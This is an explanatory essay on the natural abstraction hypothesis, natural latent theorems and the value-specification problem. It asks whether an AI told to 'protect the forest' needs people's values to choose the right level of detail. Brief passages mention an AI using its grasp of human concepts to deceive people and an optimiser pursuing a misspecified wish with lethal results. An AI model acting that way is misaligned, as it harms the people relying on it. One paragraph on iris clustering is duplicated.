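# Natural abstractions at many levels of detail: does choosing the right level require already knowing the intended values?

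## The hypothesis, the problem of stating values, and the question between them

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture from artificial intelligence (AI) research that the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, so that minds with very different designs end up using many of the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has developed it in a long series of essays. Most of the interest in it comes from AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people actually want. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about particular atoms. An AI that already had the concept of a tree would be easier to instruct than one that needed engineers to define trees in terms of physics.

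### Summaries that many minds would use

An abstraction keeps a little of the information about a thing and discards the rest. The usual example is a box of gas. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth describes molecules bouncing around so chaotically that the smallest uncertainty about their positions grows until an observer knows nothing useful about any one of them. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay fixed, and these are all that anyone can use to predict the gas a short while later. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth explains that even an alien or a superintelligence would have to rely on the same few quantities, because any real observer starts with some uncertainty.

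Solid objects work in a similar way. A gear contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but someone predicting how the gearbox will behave needs only the gear's angle of rotation. In Daniel Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth counted about six parameters for the position of a water bottle, which contains something like 10^23 particles. Filan pointed out that the lid might be open or closed, and Wentworth agreed that this would add a few more parameters.

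A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that a wide range of capable minds would find worth using because of the world's own structure. Wentworth divides the hypothesis about these summaries into three claims: abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems have a summary that has far fewer dimensions than the system but contains all the information that matters far away from it, whether in space, time or number of causal steps. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds, biological or artificial, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

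These claims can fail separately. The world might abstract well even if people divide it into categories peculiar to them, or people might use natural concepts that a neural network doesn't need.

One of Wentworth's arguments in the same interview is based on how babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and everything else. A learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would need about 2^1,000,000 examples to find the right rule, so babies must start with a strong bias towards certain concepts. The structure of the world could explain that bias, but so could the structure of the human brain. The argument therefore supports agreement among people much better than agreement between people and machines.

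The evidence on machines is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's programme, lists cases on both sides. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess concepts that human players use, but networks with the same design and the same order of training data have learned different representations of the same mathematical task. *Convergent abstraction hypothesis* (2026) offers a more modest reading, on which learners agree because they face similar data and similar pressures, and may stop agreeing when those change. For example, an image classifier and a person agree about photographs of apples, but when someone adds a little carefully computed noise, the classifier labels the apple a toaster while the person still sees an apple.

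### The problem of stating what one wants

The value-specification problem is how to state what people want precisely enough that a powerful optimiser pursuing the stated goal brings about what they meant. An optimiser here is anything that steers towards a given outcome by whatever route works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, gives the example of someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The person has a device that brings about outcomes but can't take instructions in English, so they specify the goal as getting her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, killing her and throwing her body high into the air. If the person rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out one bad outcome, and the person cannot foresee all the others.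 They specified distance but left out her survival, her health, her state of mind and many other things they care about. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

Present-day AI systems do understand English, and Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this changed the problem considerably. GPT-4 already gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally did what its users meant. Barnett inferred that people could soon ask such a model to judge any outcome and get a verdict about as reliable as an ordinary person's, which he considered an adequate solution to value specification. He did not infer that the model cared about acting on the verdict. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could understand human values, and that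 his point was about how much one has to get it to want.

### Retargeting the search

If an AI and its makers share concepts, the makers might not have to write a specification at all. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes using a concept the AI already has, an approach he calls retargeting the search. It assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has an internal concept for a suitable target, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process, a part of the system that accepts any goal and works out how to reach it. Engineers with good enough interpretability tools, which read a network's internal workings, would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth's 2025 update keeps this plan.

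The proposal would solve inner alignment, the difficulty of getting a system to pursue the goal its makers chose. Wentworth acknowledges that outer alignment, the difficulty of choosing the right goal, would remain, and he thinks that aiming a superintelligence at almost the right target would be fatal. He also expects finding the concept to be more like composing a description in the AI's internal vocabulary than looking through a list. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in that vocabulary than "human values".

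Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* questioned both assumptions. One pointed out that the chess program Stockfish owes much of its speed to heuristics that help only with winning. Someone who retargeted it at keeping as many pawns as possible would find its stored endgame solutions useless. Another commenter doubted that anyone could easily retarget the search in an adult human, even with tools to read and edit the brain. Wentworth expected that it would basically work, because people already take on wildly different tasks all the time. If he is right, at least one kind of mind contains a search process that others can retarget.

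*The pointer resolution problem* (2024) raises the possibility that an AI represents what people care about, but only in a very fuzzy form. A commenter on the 2025 update adds that "love" and "humour" may depend on the architecture of the human mind and so come less naturally to an AI. This seems a fair worry about love, but it applies much less to physical things like trees, where the hypothesis is strongest.

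### Having a concept, identifying it, adopting it

An AI that has our concepts is still two steps away from having our goals, though it is easy to assume that the first implies the second. A system has a concept when it uses that concept to represent and predict the world. The first step is for people to identify, among everything the system represents, the concept their goal is about. The second is for the system to adopt that concept as a goal, which means planning to bring about what the concept describes.

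One commenter on the hypothesis uses two chess players to illustrate the gap between having someone's concepts and adopting their goals. Both players may use exactly the same concepts, such as material advantage and king safety, while each tries to beat the other. An AI could likewise learn that people dislike some behaviour without coming to dislike it, and the commenter notes that understanding human concepts well would make such a system better at deceiving people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a passage that Barnett quotes, makes a similar point about contraception. People can work out that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only to promote reproduction, but knowing this doesn't put them off contraceptives.

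The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about having concepts, and the rewiring step in Wentworth's plan is a method for getting a system to adopt one, but someone still has to identify which concept the system should adopt.

### The menu and the forest

A reader commenting on *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post that GPT-4 wrote with feedback from Chris Leong, compared natural abstractions to a menu. The reader suggested that if the hypothesis is true, it should identify the menu of norms from which people choose, and that which norms to choose is a separate question. Another participant doubted that morality has such a menu, since there may be infinitely many valid moralities. The comparison is also useful beyond norms. The shared menu is then the set of natural abstractions available in an environment, from which agents select,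 whatever their goals.

How much such a menu helps depends partly on its length. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good summaries of the world exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is one natural set of them, which both people and AIs use. The commenter thinks that only the unique version would make alignment much easier, and that rival schools within a single science are evidence against it. The commenter is still hopeful, because an AI might learn enough useful concepts to include the human ones, but few enough for people to search through.

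Natural abstractions also differ in level, or granularity, which is how much detail a concept keeps. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a computer running a program, which can be described by its electrons, by the voltages at various points on its chips, or as an idealised logical circuit. Each step from electrons to circuit discards a vast amount of information but loses little predictive accuracy, and the voltages remain a good summary even after someone has thought of the circuit. Wentworth accepts that some people use finer-grained concepts than others, such as several kinds of snow, but he thinks each concept is still unambiguous.

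Suppose a public agency puts a capable AI in charge of an old woodland and tells it to "protect the forest". At least four plausible natural abstractions fit the instruction. An individual tree is a solid object, like the water bottle. A species is a pattern that many trees share, and Wentworth observes that a DNA sequence common to many similar trees can be a natural abstraction because it carries information about trees far away. The ecosystem includes the fungi, insects, birds and soil as well as the trees. Total tree cover is a single number that helps predict shade or water run-off across the region.

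Now suppose bark beetles infest a stand of old spruce. An AI aiming to protect individual trees would treat every infested trunk it could reach. One aiming to protect species might let the whole stand die, provided that spruce was thriving elsewhere, and spend its effort on the last few yews in the wood. One aiming to protect the ecosystem might leave the beetles alone, since dead trunks feed and shelter many other creatures. One aiming for total cover might find it quickest to fell the spruce and plant something that grows faster. An AI that understood the woodland perfectly could respond in any of these ways. To choose between them, it would also need to know the intended level, which is the level at which the people giving the goal want others to understand it.

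The whole argument runs as follows.

1. Capable minds in the same world learn many of the same natural abstractions, and most everyday human concepts are among them.
2. A capable AI will therefore have the concepts in which people state their goals, including those to do with forests.
3. People who want to give the AI a goal can skip the work of defining these concepts. They need to identify the right one on the shared menu and get the AI to adopt it.
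4. The menu holds concepts at several levels of detail that fit the same instruction.
5. An AI aimed at one level will sometimes act very differently from an AI aimed at another.
6. Identifying the right concept therefore includes identifying the intended level.
7. The intended level depends on what people value about the thing in question, so whoever chooses the level may need to know those values already. Defenders of the menu had hoped to do without that knowledge.

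Steps 1 to 3 make the hopeful case. Critics can grant all three for the sake of argument, since their objection starts at step 4. A defender can accept that levels exist and matter but still dispute the conclusion in either of two ways.

The shared menu helps with the value-specification problem if its levels are few and distinct, or if choosing the level does not already require the intended values. In the first case, choosing among *n* options takes log₂ *n* bits of information, so four distinct levels would require only two bits, which a rough hint from the agency might supply. If the levels shaded into one another, a rough hint would leave many similar levels to choose from. In the second case, something short of a statement of the agency's values could settle the level, however many levels there are.

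## What the natural latent theorems settle and what they leave to be chosen

The hopeful case starts from the claim that capable minds in the same world learn many of the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalized part of that claim by proving when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the first agent's concept, however differently the two models work inside. The guarantee applies to a particular pair of things that both agents observe, and different pairs can give concepts at different levels of detail.

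### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Both are Bayesian: they assign probabilities to what they might see and update them on evidence. They agree on all the probabilities for X₁ and X₂ but may reach them in different ways. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice thinks that a series of numbers comes from rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. The die's bias is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly.

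A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two parts are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

If X₁ is the first hundred rolls of a die and X₂ is the next hundred, the die's bias mediates between them. Early rolls help predict later ones only by revealing the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it.

Λ is redundant if each part on its own is enough to work it out, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

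Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which anyone can tell from any small patch of the bike.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant, because one can know it without looking at either variable. A natural latent meets both conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives an example with two drawings. Alice draws green and purple lines at random and sends Bob a copy of the green ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two drawings because they contain all the information that either drawing provides about the other, and all of them appear in both.

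### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell explain that any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Λ, and this includes the information about Λ′, because X₁ and X₂ each reveal Λ′.

In the exact case, a short calculation proves that Λ determines Λ′. Given a value of Λ, let p be the probability that Λ′ takes some value v. Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so each function gives v with probability p, and the probability that both do is also p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the probability that both give v is p². Hence p = p², and p must be 0 or 1.

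Suppose Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two parts. Alice's mediates and Bob's is redundant, so Alice's determines Bob's. Bob's also determines Alice's, by the same argument with the roles swapped. The two latents therefore contain exactly the same information, though perhaps under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

The translatability theorem covers the case where Bob's latent mediates but may not be natural. If Alice's latent also mediates and the agents agree on the probabilities for X₁ and X₂, then she can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

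The "if" direction follows from the central theorem, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the "only if" direction, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his mediator. Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, so she must be able to work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's doesn't. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, the researcher knows that these activations encode the bias of the die, possibly mixed with other things. Retargeting the search would require this kind of knowledge.

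### How much error the theorems allow

Real observations are noisy, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of their theorems that allow for error. The mediation error is how many bits X₁ and X₂ still share once someone knows the latent. The redundancy error is how many bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after someone sees only one part. If Λ has a mediation error of ε_med and Λ′ has a redundancy error of ε_red, then knowing Λ leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

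In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, but the median is only approximately redundant, because the batches may have different medians if the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing the second batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful count lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch fully determines its own median.

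Some error is almost always unavoidable. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) takes a random bit and a copy that noise replaces with a fresh random bit 1% of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but nothing except a constant can be determined with certainty both from the original alone and from the noisy copy alone.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how small the errors can be when two noisy views follow a joint bell curve. As the views become nearly identical, a latent that explains everything they share still contains almost half a bit of information that can't be recovered from one view alone. The same half bit appears in the die example. If Alice has seen one long run of rolls and Bob shows her another of equal length, doubling her data halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information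 however long the runs are. Two observers with different evidence would therefore have closely matching but not identical concepts.

These half-bit results allow a latent to contain some randomness of its own, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's proofs are cleanest for latents that are functions of the data. Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, gave a computer-checked proof that if a random natural latent exists with a small total error, a deterministic one exists with at most 1,771 times that error. Commenters have since reduced the factor to 96, and Lorell expects the true figure to be between about 2 and 5. With a factor of 96, a random latent with a total error of 0.01 bits would guarantee a deterministic one with a total error of at most 0.96 bits.

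### Choosing the parts

All these results take X₁ and X₂ as given. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the agents can agree on a way to split what they observe into parts. They suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for parts that have natural latents and use words for those latents. They add that working out which words refer to latents over which parts would still be hard.

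Whether a natural latent exists depends on how the system is split into parts. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of three flips of a biased coin, which have no natural latent because a single flip is far too little evidence to work out the bias. If the parts are two batches of 500 flips of the same coin, the bias is approximately a natural latent. A commenter on the post points out a similar problem with "dog", which isn't redundant over atoms because you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. Even one whole dog is a poor guide to the general properties of dogs, since it might have three legs. The post therefore uses random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts.

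The split also determines which latent the agents find. If two cylinders of gas have pistons that push against each other until they settle, the gases end up at the same pressure but may have different temperatures. The natural latent between the two cylinders is pressure alone, while between two regions inside one cylinder it is pressure and temperature.

### An illustration with leaves

The same thing happens with the levels of detail in a wood. In this invented example, each genus has two yes-or-no traits, each species adds three more, and each individual tree adds another five. Each trait is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others. A genus then carries 2 bits of information, a species 5 bits including those of its genus, and an individual tree 10 bits. A leaf reveals all ten traits of its tree, along with details peculiar to that leaf, such as insect damage.

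Alice and Bob each pick up a leaf. If both leaves come from the same tree, they share all ten traits and nothing else, so those 10 bits are a natural latent. If the leaves come from different trees of the same species, the natural latent is the 5 bits that describe the species. If they come from different species in the same genus, the natural latent is the 2 bits that describe the genus. The table shows the result of trying each set of traits on each pair of leaves.

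| Source of the two leaves | Traits of the genus (2 bits) | Traits of one leaf's species (5 bits) | Traits of one leaf's tree (10 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 8 shared bits unexplained | 5 shared bits unexplained | Natural latent |
| Two trees of one species | 3 shared bits unexplained | Natural latent | 5 bits missing from the other leaf |
| Two species of one genus | Natural latent | 3 bits missing from the other leaf | 8 bits missing from the other leaf |

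Unexplained bits are failures of mediation, and missing bits are failures of redundancy. Each pair of leaves has exactly one natural latent, so any two agents with a natural latent for that pair must have the same one. But the theorems don't rank the pairs. Alice may be thinking about species while Bob is thinking about individual trees. Her 5 bits are among his 10, so a translation exists, but Bob can't tell from the theorems which of his bits she has in mind.

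The theorems still narrow the options greatly. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways for a concept to keep some of the ten traits and ignore the others. The three kinds of pair leave only three of these. If Alice and Bob knew that no other pairs mattered, Alice could tell Bob which concept she meant with about 1.6 bits of information. This supports the hopeful view that most of a concept's definition is settled before anyone states a goal.

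Alice and Bob also don't have to agree on exactly which leaves to compare, only on the kind of pair. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* notes that many ways of splitting a system typically give approximately the same latent. In the wood, any two leaves from one tree reveal the same 10 bits, and any two trees of one species reveal the same 5.

There may be many more kinds of pair, though. One commenter on the post considers dogs with three legs and grey fur, which share those two traits as well as the general properties of dogs. Every subset of dogs could give a composite latent like this, and the commenter argues that no AI could learn them all, so something else must determine which ones it learns. In the illustration, someone could pair up trees of one species that match in a few chosen individual traits. There are 30 ways to choose some but not all of the five traits, and each gives another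 natural latent, with more detail than the species and less than an individual tree.

Such pairs look contrived, and the reason may be one that another commenter gave in answer to a similar worry about the green lines. The commenter thinks the two drawings are arbitrary, not the latent, because the drawings have no connection with anything else and so aren't worth reasoning about. If Alice's lines started an art movement popular with business owners, a visitor who saw them on someone's wall would learn something useful. This is a good reason to ignore most contrived pairs, but it relies on a judgement about which things are worth reasoning about, which the theorems don't supply. That judgement could rest on how the world is built, on what the agent wants, or on both.

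Another problem is that a mixed collection may have no natural latent. Take two leaves from one species and a third from another species of the same genus. All three show the traits of the genus, but the two from one species share 3 further bits that the genus doesn't explain, so the three leaves together have no natural latent. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes the same argument about firs and acacias, and concludes that the set of all individual trees has no natural latent either. The commenter proposes building concepts in layers. "Fir" summarises individual firs, "acacia" summarises individual acacias, and "tree" summarises what fir, acacia, elm and the other types have in common. More layers could follow, up to plants and living organisms.

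An AI that has to "protect the forest" would thus have to group the trees before the theorems could help it, and there are several reasonable groupings. It could even compare two large random batches of leaves from all over the forest. From either batch, it could roughly estimate the proportions of the different species, just as it could estimate the bias of a die from many rolls. Those proportions describe the forest as a whole, and the AI could not learn them from a single tree or species.

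The DNA sequence common to a tree species, which Wentworth calls its consensus genome, is a real example of a species-level latent. Given that sequence and some general background knowledge, most trees of the species are approximately independent of one another, and a moderate-sized sample of them is enough to estimate the sequence well. Wentworth points out that people could tell that something carried this information long before anyone knew the sequence, so two minds can both use the concept even if only one of them has sequenced any DNA. By the same reasoning, each tree's own genome is a natural latent over the cells of that tree. An AI looking after yews could have both concepts, and the theorems would apply equally well to each.

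Condensation, a newer theory, may better explain how such concepts fit together. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) presents it as a theory of how descriptions of the world divide into conceptual parts, with an index for different groups of the observed variables. According to *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026), the theory gives conditions under which two agents will use the same latent variables. Such an index could list both a species and an individual tree, but it would not be enough to choose between them.

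### When the agents only nearly agree

The theorems tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to what they observe. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell show what can go wrong when the agents' probabilities differ.

Their example is a channel that takes in a message of a million random bits and outputs a million bits. If the channel works, the output is identical to the input. If it is broken, the output is random and independent of the input. Alice assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to its working. The natural latent between input and output is the whole message for Alice but empty for Bob, because he expects the input and output to have nothing in common.

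Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit, yet one contains a million bits and the other contains none. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, meaning that about 50 bits of evidence would bring either agent round to the other's view. Longer messages make the mismatch worse, and the difference between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence. So no general theorem can guarantee that agents with a small divergence will have similar natural latents.

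Wentworth and Lorell considered a different measure of closeness, since Alice and Bob do seem to have very different beliefs. But they were reluctant to give up the divergence because they hope to connect their work to thermodynamics. They also considered building the latent by resampling, which means redrawing each part of the data from what the other parts lead the agent to expect. Alice and Bob would still disagree about how likely each value of the resampled latent was, but they would agree, to within about 100 bits rather than a million, on what each value implied about the message. In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell extended this result beyond the channel, with a bound that weakens as the number of variables grows.

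*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole. It answers that the agents make different predictions, so they could in principle settle the matter by experiment. Alice and Bob could send one message through the channel and see what came out. One commenter on the tiny-mixtures post adds that realistic agents might keep two separate hypotheses, each with its own latent, and weigh them against each other. Both replies are convincing for the channel, where one test is enough.

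In the wood, for example, a forester might be almost certain that two stems grow from a single root, while an AI is almost certain that they are separate trees of the same species. In the illustration, leaves from the two stems would then give the forester a 10-bit latent and the AI a 5-bit one, even though both were trying to compare the same two things. They could settle the disagreement by digging down to the roots. Where both have plenty of evidence about how the parts are connected, the loophole hardly weakens the guarantee at any given level. The guarantee is much less secure for situations nobody has observed yet, such as the wood's response to an untried treatment, because the only decisive experiment might be the treatment itself.

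## The case that goals only pick from a fixed list

The natural latent theorems start from a given pair of things and don't explain why agents would compare those things and not others. Proponents of the natural abstraction hypothesis think the physical world also mostly determines which things agents compare. On their view, an agent's goals affect which natural abstractions it uses, but not which ones exist. Wentworth told Filan that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, and hopes to show that evolution and training select minds whose internal organisation reflects that structure.

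### What chaos leaves to predict with

The proponents' clearest example is the box of gas, where chaos soon leaves only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume useful for prediction. Suppose each collision between molecules made any error in a molecule's estimated position ten times larger. Someone who knew the position to within a trillionth of the box's width would have no idea where the molecule was after about twelve collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would gain only three more collisions.

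According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the best possible forecast is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each arrangement of molecules from the three quantities that survive.

In a conversation with Wentworth, Martín Soto questioned whether this holds regardless of what the observer cares about. He suggested that people find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would find it useless. Wentworth replied that the usual few quantities would still summarise the evidence. The particle's position is part of the later state of the gas, so nobody can use earlier measurements to forecast it better than those quantities allow.

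The reasoning is easier to see in symbols. Let O be everything an observer measured earlier, F the state of the gas some time later, and s(O) the energy, particle number and volume. Chaos makes it true, to a very good approximation, that

P(F | O) = P(F | s(O))

A goal concerns some feature of the later state, g(F), such as where one particle is. Because the equation holds for the whole state, it also holds for every feature of it:

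P(g(F) | O) = P(g(F) | s(O))

Changing the goal changes g, but for any g, the only useful information from O is in s(O). An agent might need only some of that information.

Soto objected that learning the pressure gives you no information about where a given particle is in the box. Wentworth answered that, roughly speaking, nobody gets to pick which macrostates to track. A macrostate is a coarse description, such as a particular pressure, that fits many different arrangements of the molecules. An observer's measurements determine what it can tell apart, and beyond that it can only choose to discard more information. Soto is right that pressure doesn't help an agent find a particular particle, but Wentworth also has a point, because nothing else the agent could measure would help either.

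Wentworth conceded that someone who cares only about the tenth most significant bit of a particle's position doesn't need any abstraction, because they can't do better than a guess made without any measurements. Such a goal shortens the list of useful summaries but adds nothing to it. Wentworth also agreed that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can sense, and that they might depend on goals if one defined them as summaries for a single chosen variable.

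The argument applies only after chaos has had time to make a system's details uninformative. This happens quickly in a gas, but in a wood, an oak's position and species and the extent of the canopy remain informative for centuries. Proponents therefore need a further argument that the useful summaries of a wood also form a fixed list.

### A list with gaps between the entries

In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth said that not caring about something has much the same effect on a mind's concepts as having no data about it. An alien that observes Earth but cares about nothing on its surface probably won't have a concept of trees, and neither will an alien that has never observed Earth. But he expects the space of natural abstractions to be approximately discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another. A mind may or may not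 use the concept of a tree, but there is no continuum of slightly different tree-like concepts to choose from.

Wentworth illustrates this with a scatter of points that form six clumps, in two rows of three. Different clustering programs will draw slightly different boundaries. They might find the six clumps, the two rows, the three columns or, if the program is poor, one big group. He doesn't expect their answers to range smoothly from six groups to one. These answers differ in how much detail they keep, so a discrete list can still contain several levels of detail.

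A commenter offered land ownership as a case in which values seem to have reshaped a concept. American law gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height until aeroplanes needed to cross it. Wentworth replied that the concepts stay the same, but people are bad at defining them formally and have to revise their definitions when new situations arise. That seems right for trees but less convincing for land ownership, because it's hard to see what in the older concept already settled who controlled the air several miles up.

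*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar. It gives the example of two programs, identical except for their goals, that turn pixels black or white on a six-by-six grid. One program scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central square. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably develop concepts of the top and bottom halves, and the second concepts of the rim and the central square.

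A defender of the hypothesis replied that every environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general and capable agent must be able to use nearly all of them, while a narrower or weaker agent uses a subset. Weak agents with similar senses or goals tend to use similar subsets. The two programs in the game are extremely narrow, so they can use different abstractions without contradicting the hypothesis. But the defender doesn't expect a continuum of abstractions in use, even among weak agents.

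Another commenter suggested putting both programs on the same board. Each program would then need to predict what the other would do, which would give it a reason to learn the other's concepts. Goals can create new natural abstractions in this way, but those abstractions then become part of the environment for everyone.

### Reasoning that is both cheap and correct

The same defender argued that capable agents would use the list because reasoning that is both correct and efficient goes through natural abstractions. An agent can always reason correctly at a more detailed level without using any abstraction, but this takes a lot of computation. An exact simulation of just 300 quantum particles with two states each can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent can also save computation by using an abstraction that doesn't match the world, but then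 its predictions will be wrong.

*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, a recent essay from Wentworth and Lorell's research programme, discusses why a water bottle seems like a natural thing to think about while its left half doesn't. One possible reason is that tracking the whole bottle takes less reasoning than tracking each half separately, and still gives correct predictions. A mind that tracked the halves separately could also predict correctly, but it would store the same motion twice. A mind that tracked only the left half and assumed the right half stayed still would save that effort, but it would be wrong as soon as someone picked up the bottle.

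The defender predicts that nearly all highly capable systems will use natural abstractions in practice, although a given system might use only some of them and still be wrong about some things. The defender accepts that a system could model the world without natural abstractions if it had exponentially more computing power, training data, or both.

The claim would be true by definition if a natural abstraction were just whatever correct reasoning uses when it takes little computation. It has content because it also requires natural abstractions to be discrete, and the defender's predictions about weaker agents depend on that requirement.

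Which concept is correct also depends on the question. Records of the number and ages of the yews in a wood might let us predict accurately, and with little effort, whether the species will survive there for another century. They would be useless for predicting whether a particular yew will fall across the footpath. The argument rules out a vast number of bad concepts but leaves several good ones at different levels of detail.

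### Goals that become known late

Soto asked Wentworth why the influence of goals on concepts didn't threaten his plan to retarget an AI's search. By the time anyone looked inside the AI, it might have developed a goal about some pattern of molecules and reshaped its concepts to fit that goal, so that people couldn't understand them.

Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. He gave the example of a game whose players don't learn the winning condition until late in the game. Resources, information and general-purpose tools are worth collecting early because they will probably be useful whatever the winning condition is. The same is true of natural abstractions, so a good player will learn many of them and be ready to learn more.

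Different agents would be more alike if they had to learn before knowing their final goals. For example, a forester might keep records for ten years before the owner decides whether the wood is for timber, flood protection or rare birds. The records have to be good enough for all three purposes. A forester working for another owner with the same three options would need much the same records, even if that owner eventually chose differently. If both foresters had known the goal from the start, one might have measured only trunks and the other counted only nests. The records they need depend on the range of possible goals, which can be the same for agents whose final goals differ.

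No agent can keep track of everything, so Wentworth's argument also relies on agents being able to learn abstractions when they need them. He thinks people could learn basically any natural abstraction if they had to, including any that an AI might use to pursue a goal about molecules. He expects an AI that is both dangerous and highly useful to have the same ability. It would probably already track the most widely relevant abstractions, which likely include most general properties of humans.

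Differences in senses should also matter less as agents become more capable. The defender who replied to *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that people can't see infrared or radio waves but came to use both concepts as their capabilities grew. Another commenter gave the example of Helen Keller, who learned to speak without being able to hear. Soto suggested that agents able to build instruments such as thermal cameras will gradually lose the peculiarities their original senses and goals gave them, and Wentworth agreed. Soto found this reasonable but said he would eventually like more quantitative arguments.

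However, learning another mind's concepts can be slow. *Abstractions are not Natural* notes that people needed years of study to understand honeybee dances. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail between two others. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, although it sometimes didn't exist. These cases are much stronger evidence that general minds can learn each other's concepts than that they already share them.

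A more general AI knows more natural abstractions. This makes it more likely to have the one that people want to give it as a goal, but it also leaves them with more alternatives to rule out.

### Words learned from a few examples

Wentworth's argument about how quickly babies learn the word "apple" also supports a fixed list, because to learn that quickly, a child must have something that rules out nearly all the possible meanings before hearing the word. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the child has already grouped its experiences into clusters and only has to learn which word goes with each cluster. If the clusters hardly overlap, about one example per cluster is enough.

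Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a child has already grouped its experiences into clusters and only has to learn which word goes with which cluster. If the clusters hardly overlap, about one example of each is enough.

They tried part of this idea on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers, which gives the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points. In each run, identifying a flower's cluster took about 1.57 bits of information, about as much as choosing among three equally likely options. Knowing a flower's cluster in one run left only about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its cluster in the other, so the two runs agreed fairly well.

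But both runs used the same program and the same four measurements. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they still need to explain why two agents would choose the same features to measure. A comment on their *Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes a similar point about concepts like "dog". The conditions for a good cluster leave a discrete and usually fairly small set of candidates, but someone still has to choose which features to compare.

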